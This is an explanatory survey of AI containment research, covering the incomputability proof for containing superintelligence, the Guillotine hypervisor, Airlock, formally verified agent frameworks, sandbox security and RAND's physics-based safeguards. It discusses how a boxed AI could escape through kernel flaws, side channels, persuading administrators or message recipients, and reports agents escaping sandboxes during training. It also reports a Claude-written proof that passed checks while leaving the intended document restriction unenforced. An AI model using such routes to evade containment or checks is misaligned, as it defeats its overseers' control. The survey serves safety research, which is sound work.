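Babcock and colleagues classify containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as using a software library, and includes keeping the off switch within reach. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or the people working on it. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness, for example by restricting it to a few multiple-choice answers. In 2016, they observed that earlier research had concentrated on heavy methods, which may allow theoretical guarantees but seemed too burdensome for competitive projects. They also thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for systems that could improve themselves. Developers would then have to accept more burdensome containment just as their systems were becoming more valuable.

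Dung and Mai call such costs a "safety tax", and illustrate the idea with a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many people would build better ones anyway because so many would gain from doing so. A strict box has the same weakness if a looser one lets its owner earn more.

Turchin estimates that his box could take hundreds or even thousands of people years of work and cost billions of dollars. He adds that new kinds of AI might make it obsolete at once. A very well isolated AI might also be useful only for abstract mathematics. He thinks rivalry between developers makes such a box unlikely, though it could make sense if countries built advanced AI together in one decades-long project, like the physics laboratory CERN.

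Conitzer's valve should be much less of a burden, since its main drawback is the time the AI spends looking for a way out. He thinks developers could arrange the incentives so that an AI soon gives up and turns to its work. But he worries that a company might leave the valve out to save even that small amount of effort.

A box can also make its owners less careful. Turchin compares this to motorcyclists who ride faster because they trust their helmets, and warns that developers with an elaborate containment system may run more dangerous experiments inside it.

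## The proof that containing a superintelligence is incomputable

All the designs so far leave some risk that a dangerous system gets past them. Operators could remove that risk if they had a program that correctly predicted, for any AI, whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that nobody can write such a program, and concluded that containment is impossible in principle. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory* (2021), has the same proof but claims only that "total containment" is impossible. The proof is sound, and its critics mostly dispute what it implies for boxing.

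### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a number below zero. The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might halt the next day or never.

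Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a librarian whose catalogue predicts whether each book will have a sequel. One author promises to look up his own book, then retire if the catalogue predicts a sequel and start writing one if it predicts none, so the catalogue is wrong about his book either way.

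A programmer can play the same trick on any supposed halting checker by writing a program that gives its own code to the checker, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. Every checker therefore gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem like this undecidable, which means that no single program can answer every case correctly. Many individual cases, like the two counting programs above, are still easy.

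Turing worked with an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions and has unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat an AI as a program R that receives an input D, which might be as complex as the state of the whole world. They then define two functions:

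- **Harm(R, D)** returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- **Control(R, D)** consults Harm. It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.

The harming problem is to write a version of Harm that is right for every program and every input. Control can't work perfectly without it. To show that it can't exist, they construct a program with two lines:

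```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

T is a pure calculation with no access to the outside world, so the first line can't hurt anyone. The second line stands for any harmful action that takes a finite time. HaltHarm reaches the second line only if the first one finishes. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect Harm.
2. Pick any program T and any input I, and ask Harm what happens when HaltHarm runs on them.
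3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm moves on to its second line and harms people, so Harm returns TRUE.
4. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to its second line and nobody comes to harm, so Harm returns FALSE.
5. Harm's answer therefore reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm solves the halting problem.
6. Turing proved that no program can do that, so a perfect Harm can't exist.

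Such a checker would be powerful enough to settle mathematical conjectures. If T searched for a counterexample to a conjecture and stopped when it found one, Harm could show whether the conjecture was true by deciding whether HaltHarm was dangerous.

To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, can take any program as part of its input, and has at least one way of harming people. Such a machine can therefore do what HaltHarm does.

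Alfonseca and colleagues also use a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to the properties "harm humans" and "display superintelligence", and warn that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

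Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only which output a program gives for each input, not how it computes that output. Intelligence may depend partly on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent. Containment also depends on a program's inner workings. A program could leak a secret by writing it into memory that someone is watching, then erase it and output something harmless. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a checker could recognise every intelligent or contained machine, although Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable. The objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

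### Judging particular programs

A month after the journal version appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that engineers only have to judge the program they are about to run, not every possible program, and that they often can. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Researchers have also proved that a particular operating system meets its specification.

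The history of the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, supports this reply. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of states (roughly, internal settings). No general method can identify busy beavers. When the journal version appeared, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof took years of work on specific machines, an approach that a general undecidability theorem could not rule out.

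CSER's distinction needs some care, because HaltHarm is itself one particular program. No checker can be right about it for every input, since it runs whatever program it receives. Examining a single AI is therefore not enough if that AI will run any program. CSER also answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It notes that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet people choose which calculations to do for reasons that others can partly predict.

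### Refusing what nobody can judge

The theorem requires Control to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, but a box only needs to block the harmful ones. Suppose a checker simulates each program in isolation for up to an hour. It allows the program if the simulation finishes without harm, and refuses it otherwise.

Given HaltHarm, this checker always refuses. If T halts within the hour, the checker sees the harmful second line coming. If T takes longer, the checker runs out of time and refuses anyway. It makes a mistake only when T would have run forever, and then it has merely blocked a harmless program. (This assumes that the simulation is accurate, which is a much harder condition to meet when harm depends on how people react.)

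The journal version acknowledges that approximate methods exist, but says that even in the best case people will face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". All the errors could be needless refusals, as with the cautious checker, but a checker that refuses nearly everything makes the AI useless.

Melo and colleagues propose a filter on the same principle. A basic neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always halts. A second program then checks the output and, if it fails, substitutes a harmless reply that has already passed the check. This guarantees that every released output has passed, but somebody has to write a check that recognises harm. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), adds that a model that halts after each output can still run forever if developers put it in a loop, as they do with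 agents. A fixed limit on the number of steps guarantees that it will stop.

### Blocking effects without predicting them

Many parts of a box work without predicting harm. An air gap stops network traffic whether or not the traffic is dangerous, and a locked door blocks people whatever their reasons for leaving. Whether these barriers hold is an engineering question. Developers can also prove things about the box's own software, which they wrote themselves, without determining what the AI inside will do.

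The incomputability proof even relies on working isolation. Running T in the first line of HaltHarm can't hurt anyone because T has no contact with the world, and Harm has to simulate dangerous programs without letting them affect anything. The journal version opens with the question of whether experts testing an AI in a hypothetical perfect box could be certain that it was safe to release. The theorem is therefore about deciding what to let out of the box, and it doesn't show that the box will fail.

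Operators face that decision every time they use the system's answers. If an answer is a program, they have to judge that program too. They could accept only programs that come with a checkable proof of safety. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

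### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof depends on unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory can be in only 2ᴹ states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker could therefore determine whether it halts by waiting that many steps.

In practice, the wait is far too long. One million bits, a tiny memory today, allow 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, while Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a workable number to check. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has a finite number of positions, roughly 10⁴⁴, so perfect play exists, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that no computer could work through them all. Checking a machine with finite memory is therefore possible in principle but not in practice, at least by brute force. A well-designed program may have a short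 proof of safety that makes the search unnecessary.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that considering only finite systems doesn't make a guarantee possible if it must cover all of them, because a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot makes that broader problem undecidable. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a certificate for the current system may not apply to its modified successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a system can change itself without restriction, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change.

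Operators could respond by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, which gives up some capability, or by halting the system after each change to check it again, which takes time. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorems can't show whether any real system would slip past its checks, which is an empirical question.

### Whether a checkable AI would be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues address the suggestion that developers stick to programs they can check. They acknowledge that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they expect a superintelligence to be written in a language that can express any computation, to have powerful sensors, and to take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

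The point about language is weak, because programmers also use fully general languages to write calculators and train-scheduling software, and those programs remain predictable. The point about usefulness is stronger. Today's AI agents write and run new code, so an AI that never ran unfamiliar programs would lose much of its value. But an agent can run unfamiliar code in a sandbox with a time limit, and neither measure requires perfectly predicting what the code will do. The authors give no argument that curing a disease requires running arbitrary programs for an unlimited time with free access to the world.

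Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be fully controlled, agrees in *On Controllability of AI* that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". But he expects people to end up with an arbitrary AI in practice. He estimates that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference attend its safety workshop. He calculates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. Otherwise, it would come from developers who had not designed for safety from the start.

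Workshop attendance is a crude measure of who designs for safety. More importantly, an AI built by careless developers is still a particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking it. Yampolskiy's worry is better understood as a practical one. Developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, so they may end up with a system that nobody designed to be checkable.

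### What the theorem says about a level of capability

The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. HaltHarm is two lines long, and a very stupid machine could run it. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary smartphone, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway because experience gives them confidence. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory can't settle whether it would.

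The theorem therefore can't show at what level of capability a box stops working, or rule out that a good enough box could hold any system. Anyone who argues that every box has a capability limit needs other evidence, such as successful escapes or manipulated gatekeepers.

Capability affects how much a cautious checker can approve. As systems produce longer programs and stranger designs, operators will probably find more answers that they can neither verify nor show to be harmful, and refusing them all will mean giving up more useful ones.

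## Two engineered boxes, Guillotine and containment verification

The incomputability theorem does not rule out barriers that block an AI without predicting what it will do. Computer scientists have proposed two that assume the AI is hostile. Guillotine (April 2025) runs the AI on its own hardware and gives people several ways to cut it off, the last of which destroys the machines. Containment verification (May 2026) uses a mathematical proof to show that the software between an AI and the world blocks every action that breaks a set of rules.

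### Separate hardware for a hostile model

A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines and controls what each of them can reach. Cloud companies use hypervisors to keep their customers' software separate on shared computers. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) redesign the hypervisor to contain something much more dangerous, an AI model. They assume that the model is fully trained and may study its box to find a way out, manipulate technicians, or try to improve itself without limit. They trust the hypervisor, the chips and the physical switches, but only partly trust the people who run the system.

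On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores, the units that carry out instructions. Each leaves traces in the shared hardware, and a guest can sometimes use them to learn what the hypervisor was doing. Guillotine is meant to close this kind of leak, called a side channel, by giving the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory.

No wire leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores do have private wires to the model's memory, so the hypervisor can pause the model, read or change what it is working on, and switch it off.

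The model can reach other devices only through channels called ports:

1. The model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor examines the request.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor contacts the network, disk or other device itself.
4. The hypervisor puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model.

Even the graphics chips, which do most of a language model's calculations, sit behind a port. Mickens and colleagues accept that all this makes a model more expensive to run.

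To prevent recursive self-improvement, the hypervisor locks the model's memory so that the model can't add program code or alter existing code. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, so that boxed models can't work together to improve one another. A model could still write better code in an answer, and a person could run that code elsewhere.

Mickens and colleagues rely on a "misbehavior detector", which they treat as a black box, to decide which requests are acceptable. They sketch some possible detectors, such as filters on the model's text or monitors of its internal calculations, but they don't design one. Guillotine supplies the detector with information and acts on its verdicts, so if the detector fails to recognise a harmful request, the hypervisor will carry it out.

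### Cutting the model off

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the usual checks. |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs. |
| Severed | The model loses every port, but its cores stay on so that operators can examine it. |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables. |
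| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them before the model can run again. |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the machines and the equipment around them. |

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. Seven administrators share a control console, where five must agree to relax the isolation and only three to tighten it. The console and the hypervisor exchange regular signals. If either stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a model couldn't free itself by cutting the connection to its administrators.

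This voting rule is a stronger version of the proposal that several people should approve a release. If a model had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, its chance of persuading at least five would be about 1 in 5,700. But the chances wouldn't be independent if one argument or piece of forged evidence could persuade everybody. Taken literally, the low threshold for tightening would also let three mistaken administrators destroy a data centre.

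Physical switches are a valuable last resort because they are hard for software to defeat. But a person or the detector has to notice a problem before anyone uses them. Destroying the machines also wouldn't stop a copy of the model that had already escaped, or a person who was already following the model's advice.

### From a design to a prototype

Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine in a 2025 operating systems workshop paper that reports no prototype. Building the whole design would require new processors with separate wiring for the model, and a hypervisor formally proven free of certain kinds of error.

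The proposal also depends on new laws, because a box constrains only the developers who use it. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require a Guillotine-style hypervisor for the riskiest models. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the hardware seals and kill switches, much as inspectors do under nuclear arms treaties. Companies that complied would face less legal liability if their models still caused harm.

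*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes a working prototype of a related idea. The prototype runs an AI agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Processor features isolate the two from each other and protect both from the computer's main operating system. Even if the agent takes over its entire virtual machine, its requests for files and network access still have to go through the supervisor.

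The supervisor also holds the agent's real passwords. It gives the agent fake ones and swaps in the real ones when it forwards an approved request. It records what the agent does in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so an agent that later defeated the supervisor couldn't erase the record of its earlier actions.

No commercial processor had the necessary features when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2026, so they imitated those features on a small development board. They ran an agent on 12 tasks with and without the extra protection, which raised the average time per task from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, or to 95.0 with the ledger on. Even the 11% delay with the ledger on is a small burden compared with the heavy containment that Babcock and colleagues thought competitive projects would reject.

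Airlock protects less than Guillotine would. The agent and the supervisor still share a processor, and Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim to have closed every covert channel. Their box also held only the agent's files and tools, while the model directing the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers. Guillotine is meant to enclose the model itself, but only after training. This is a serious gap because agents have escaped their sandboxes during training, according to an OpenAI report that Abdollahi and colleagues cite.

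### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

A language model produces text, and a program called an agentic framework turns that text into actions such as opening a file. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) suggests proving that this program is safe without assuming anything about the model. Programmers wrote the framework line by line, so they can analyse it in ways that nobody can yet analyse a large neural network.

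The proof represents the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action, which specialists in software verification call "havoc". The framework has to obey the rules whether the AI is helpful, hostile or random. This is possible because the framework accepts only certain types of action, such as "read this file", and handles each type in a fixed way.

The rules can refer only to things the framework can check: the requested action, its details, the framework's response, and what has happened so far. They can include "write only to this folder" but not "never deceive anyone." This restriction lets Moon and Varshney avoid the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved unsolvable, because their framework does easy checks, such as comparing an address with a list, and never has to predict harm.

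### The theorem

Moon and Varshney describe each step of the framework with four symbols:

- *s* is the state of the framework before the step.
- *a* is the action the AI requests.
- *e* is the event that follows, meaning what the framework does about the request. If it refuses, *e* is an event with no outside effect.
- *s′* is the state afterwards.

The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true if the step obeys the rules and false if it doesn't.

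The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model *M* is a simplified account of safe behaviour, with a policy Πᴹ. The implementation *I* describes the framework in more detail and has its own version of the policy, Πᴵ. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **A1: the abstract model is safe.** For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, every step of *M* satisfies Πᴹ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁).
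- **A2: the implementation follows the abstract model.** *M* and *I* start in matching states. Whenever *I* takes a step from a state that matches one in *M*, *M* can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state. If the step in *M* satisfies Πᴹ, the step in *I* satisfies Πᴵ.

The conclusion is that every step of *I* satisfies Πᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁), whatever actions the AI chooses.

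In the proof, the two descriptions start in matching states, and A2 supplies a matching step of *M* for each step of *I* in turn. This gives a run of *M* with exactly the actions that the AI chose. By A1, every step in that run is safe, and by A2 the corresponding steps of *I* are safe as well.

So far, this result is about a mathematical description. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface and corresponds to some event *e* in *I*, which they call effect exclusivity. If that is true, every outside effect obeys Πᴵ. If the agent has any other way to affect the world, the theorem doesn't cover it.

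### What Moon and Varshney verified

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that reduces agent software to its essentials. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their version of PocketFlow accepts four types of action and enforces three rules:

- The agent may read files only within its workspace folder.
- It may use only the tools on an approved list.
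- It must stop after a set number of steps.

Dafny confirmed A1 and A2 for this policy and then translated the verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. Moon and Varshney also tested the Python version with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

Writing proofs like these used to take experts a lot of time. Here, Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two sample agents, Dafny accepted every final proof and needed at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the software. Moon and Varshney call this the first such verification of an agentic framework, but they haven't yet shown that the method works on larger frameworks, which might have dozens of types of action.

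One of the sample agents also showed that a proof can be valid without enforcing the intended restriction. The agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the proof template had rules for tools and file paths and none for documents. When Claude could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the list had no tool calls in it, and the proof didn't check the documents at all. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic quality checks missed the problem.

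Claude did better when it couldn't see the code. It then treated each opened document as a tool call, so the rule applied to documents after all. Moon and Varshney conclude that their method needs another check to confirm that each rule applies to something the agent actually does.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the model as an adversary and sets out to prove containment at the point where requests become actions. However, it assumes that the software running the agent is correct, which is part of what Moon and Varshney try to prove.

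### An agent with three permissions

Suppose a company gives an agent these permissions:

```
Read(file)            if the file is in the project folder
Write(file, text)     if the file is in the drafts folder
Send(address, text)   if the address belongs to Alice or Bob
```

PocketFlow's verified version has no rules for writing files or sending messages, but engineers could extend the method to cover them. A rule could, for example, let an agent write only to a drafts folder. If the agent asked to overwrite a payroll file stored elsewhere, the framework would do nothing. A proof would establish that no sequence of requests could produce a write outside the folder, whereas ordinary testing could check only some sequences.

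The guarantee depends on what the rules mean. In the PocketFlow proof, a file counts as inside the workspace if its path begins with the workspace folder's path. But a folder can contain a shortcut to a file somewhere else, so a request could satisfy this definition and still reach a file outside the workspace. Airlock refuses to follow shortcuts that lead out of the permitted folder.

The proof also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system beneath the framework. Suppose the agent writes a file to the drafts folder, which it is allowed to do, but a flaw in the operating system makes the write also change something elsewhere on the computer. The framework has handled the request correctly, but the second change doesn't correspond to any event in the proof, so effect exclusivity is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

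The proof also doesn't protect Bob from a persuasive message, because the framework checks his address but doesn't check the meaning of the text. The agent could convince him to run a program from the drafts folder on his own computer, using only permitted steps. It could also read a confidential file in the project folder and send the contents to Alice, who may have no right to see them.

A policy can take account of past events, so the company could tighten the rules by forbidding messages after the agent has opened a confidential file, or by allowing only three messages a day. Such limits reduce what the agent can reveal and how long it has to persuade anyone, but they can't detect whether a particular message is manipulative.

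### How reliable the layers underneath are

Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, which should limit the damage if the agent gets around the framework. Much then depends on the sandbox and the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

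Sandboxes differ in how much of the kernel they expose. Containers share the computer's kernel, so a kernel flaw that affects one container affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Lightweight virtual machines each have their own kernel. A third type puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products of these types on how well each resists escape, how much it reveals about the host computer, whether its owner can add further protections, and how quickly it receives security fixes. No product met the paper's standard on all four.

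Over the 24 months to May 2026, public records listed 11 flaws in the software at the core of the five products and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. Many of the kernel flaws can't be reached from inside a well-built sandbox, so the kernel count overstates how many a sandboxed program could exploit. Still, the difference suggests that a sandbox is much safer if it keeps programs away from the kernel.

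Fixes often existed long before users got them. The developers of the core software usually published a fix the same day they announced the flaw. But two of the five products had not updated that software for more than a year, so they lacked fixes for serious flaws. A more careful operator could avoid this risk without inventing anything new.

Undiscovered flaws are harder to assess. One of the five products had no reported flaws in its core software, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public programme of automated testing for it and no academic study of it, so they treat its safety as unmeasured.

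A capable AI could find flaws that people have missed. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that a standard virtual machine can't contain a modern agent that is good at hacking.

Hardware like Guillotine's could make effect exclusivity much more believable. If the model's only physical connection to the outside is through ports, every request has to reach the hypervisor, and a proof like Moon and Varshney's could show that the hypervisor applies its rules correctly. Engineers would still have to trust the chips, and people who receive permitted messages would be no better protected than before.

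### Whether the guarantee weakens as AI improves

Moon and Varshney say their guarantee doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Methods that rely on a model's training or written reasoning may fail once the model learns to get around them. Their method instead requires the running software to match the proof, and switching to a better model doesn't change whether it does. They add that engineers can trace and fix any mismatch they find.

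This is correct for requests that go through the checked interface. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one it leaves out. If the rules forbid writing to the payroll file, the framework will block the write however capable the AI is. Most other parts of a box work only up to some level of capability.

But the assumptions behind the guarantee become harder to satisfy as the agent becomes more capable. A flaw in the operating system may be harmless while the agent is too weak to exploit it, but may let a stronger agent escape, even though the software and the proof haven't changed. Engineers can fix flaws they know about, but a stronger AI is more likely to find one before they do.

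Permitted actions also become more dangerous as the AI improves. If a weak model and a superintelligence each sent Bob a 200-word message, the proof would apply equally to both, but the superintelligence would be much more likely to get what it wanted from him. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their method doesn't cover deception or manipulation, and recommend combining it with other safeguards.

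Developers may also give more capable agents more permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. It now routinely grants that access because its developers get more done. Anthropic thinks failures have become less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

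Moon and Varshney warn that a broader interface weakens the guarantee. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof can show that the framework passed the command on correctly, but it can't limit what the command does. Many of today's agents need that permission to write and test software. Developers could confine those commands to a sandbox, but the agent's limits would then depend on the sandbox, which the proof doesn't cover.

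## RAND's case that physical limits bind even a superintelligence

RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater have looked for safeguards with a firmer basis than the hardware and operating systems that Moon and Varshney's proof relies on. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises their 2025 report of the same name. They hypothesise that the limits set by computation, information theory and physics apply to every agent, however intelligent, so a safeguard based on those limits need not fail as AI improves.

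RAND doesn't expect a perfect defence. It wants safeguards that force a superintelligence to use up time, computing power or energy, and that make it more likely someone will notice the attack. It proposes treating superintelligence as a threat model, the security engineering term for an exact statement of what an attacker can do. Engineers can then ask whether a particular design is secure enough against that attacker.

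### Three kinds of limit

Some limits are computational. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need about five trillion years to try half of them. There are also limits on moving information. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that an attacker can't copy data out of a building faster than the connection carries it. At one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days.

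The third kind concerns physical action, which takes energy and can't have effects that travel faster than light. Physics also limits foresight. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until its large-scale motion becomes unpredictable, and that no amount of intelligence can remove quantum uncertainties.

More intelligence also stops helping once a task is done perfectly. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so a person who looked up every move in the solution could draw against a superintelligence.

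The computational limits are the weakest of these, because a clever attacker looks for a shortcut instead of trying every key. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that complexity theory mostly describes methods that must solve every case of a problem, so a timetabling problem that is intractable in general may still be easy for one particular school. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns, so an AI may not need to solve the hardest problems. Most encryption in use today has no proof of security. Experts believe it is hard to break, but Lohn warns that a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it.

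### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a story in which Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan begins with the ability to find stored keys and ends with the ability to invent new physics. Alice and Bob add four safeguards along the way, which make sense as answers to four attacks:

1. AIvan breaks into Alice's computer and finds the key there. Alice and Bob move their keys to devices with no connection to any network.
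2. AIvan picks up the faint radio waves that those devices give off. Alice and Bob put the devices inside Faraday cages.
3. AIvan attacks the encrypted message itself with a quantum computer, which could break much of the encryption on the internet. Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, based on problems that experts believe are hard even for quantum computers.
4. AIvan discovers mathematics that makes those problems easy. Alice and Bob switch to a one-time pad, which doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

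### A pad for three bits

A one-time pad is a random string of bits as long as the message. Alice and Bob each hold a copy, use it once and destroy it.

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on eight possible messages, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Alice wants to send 101, and the pad is 011. She compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and sends the result, 110. Bob compares 110 with his copy of the pad in the same way and recovers 101.

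AIvan intercepts 110 and tries every pad:

| Pad AIvan tries | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| 000 | 110 |
| 001 | 111 |
| 010 | 100 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 010 |
| 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 000 |
| 111 | 001 |

Each of the eight messages appears exactly once. Since all the pads are equally likely, the intercepted text doesn't help AIvan tell which message was sent. If AIvan already put the chance of 101 at 90% based on other evidence, it is still 90%.

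The same is true at any length. Write *m* for the message, *c* for the intercepted text and *n* for the number of bits. Exactly one of the 2ⁿ pads turns *m* into *c*, so the probability of seeing *c* is 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message was. By Bayes' rule:

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*c* | *m*) × P(*m*) / P(*c*) = 2⁻ⁿ × P(*m*) / 2⁻ⁿ = P(*m*)

The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. A more intelligent AI could work through the table faster but still couldn't tell which row was right. Ordinary encryption, by contrast, uses a short key for a long message, so usually only one key turns the intercepted text into sensible prose. The text then contains enough information to identify the message, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects it.

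### How a pad can still fail

The proof assumes that the pad is random, secret and used only once. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* mentions that one-time pads failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. Reusing a pad is one known cause of failure, and it let American codebreakers read some Soviet messages. If Alice encrypts a second message, 100, with the same pad, she sends 111. AIvan compares this with the earlier 110 and learns that the two messages differ only in their last bit.

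AIvan could also try to predict the pad, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater want one generated from true randomness, which a device that measures quantum events could supply. If AIvan's new physics made those events predictable, Shannon's theorem would still be true, but Alice's pad would no longer be random.

A pad also doesn't stop tampering. If AIvan flips the first bit of 110 on its way to Bob, Bob will decode 001 instead of 101. That could be disastrous if the message is an instruction to a power station, so Alice and Bob also need a code that detects changes.

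Lohn doubts that an AI could break a mathematical limit, and thinks it would more likely find an unexpected way to make the limit's assumptions false. For example, AIvan might persuade Bob to photograph his pad.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimp that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine ladders, arrows or helicopters. People may be making the same mistake when they call an attack physically impossible. This is a good argument against relying on a Faraday cage, whose designers have to think of every signal that could get through. It is a weaker argument against a one-time pad, because Shannon's proof covers every way of analysing the intercepted text, including ways nobody has imagined. But the proof doesn't cover attacks on Bob or the room where he keeps his pad, so an attack nobody has imagined could still work there.

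### Keeping a secret from an AI and using its answers

AIvan is an outsider trying to learn a secret, whereas a boxed AI writes messages that its operators want to read. Encrypting those messages would keep eavesdroppers out, but the operators would still decode them and read whatever the AI had chosen to write. The pad's guarantee covers only information the AI lacks, so it can't make the AI's own messages safe to use.

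The plan for a cryptographic box ignores this difference. It would confine a superintelligence with perfect secrecy, and a commenter asks how anyone would know that it worked if no output ever came out. The plan's author replies that people would soon notice a leak, because the superintelligence would transform the world and probably make Earth uninhabitable. By then it would be too late to act, and if the box didn't leak, its owners would get nothing from the AI inside.

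Physical limits can at least restrict how much information leaves a box. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a sealed, layered room with airtight doors, and puts its cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The room is meant to keep the operator from sending more than a fixed number of bits to the outside world during a session with the AI.

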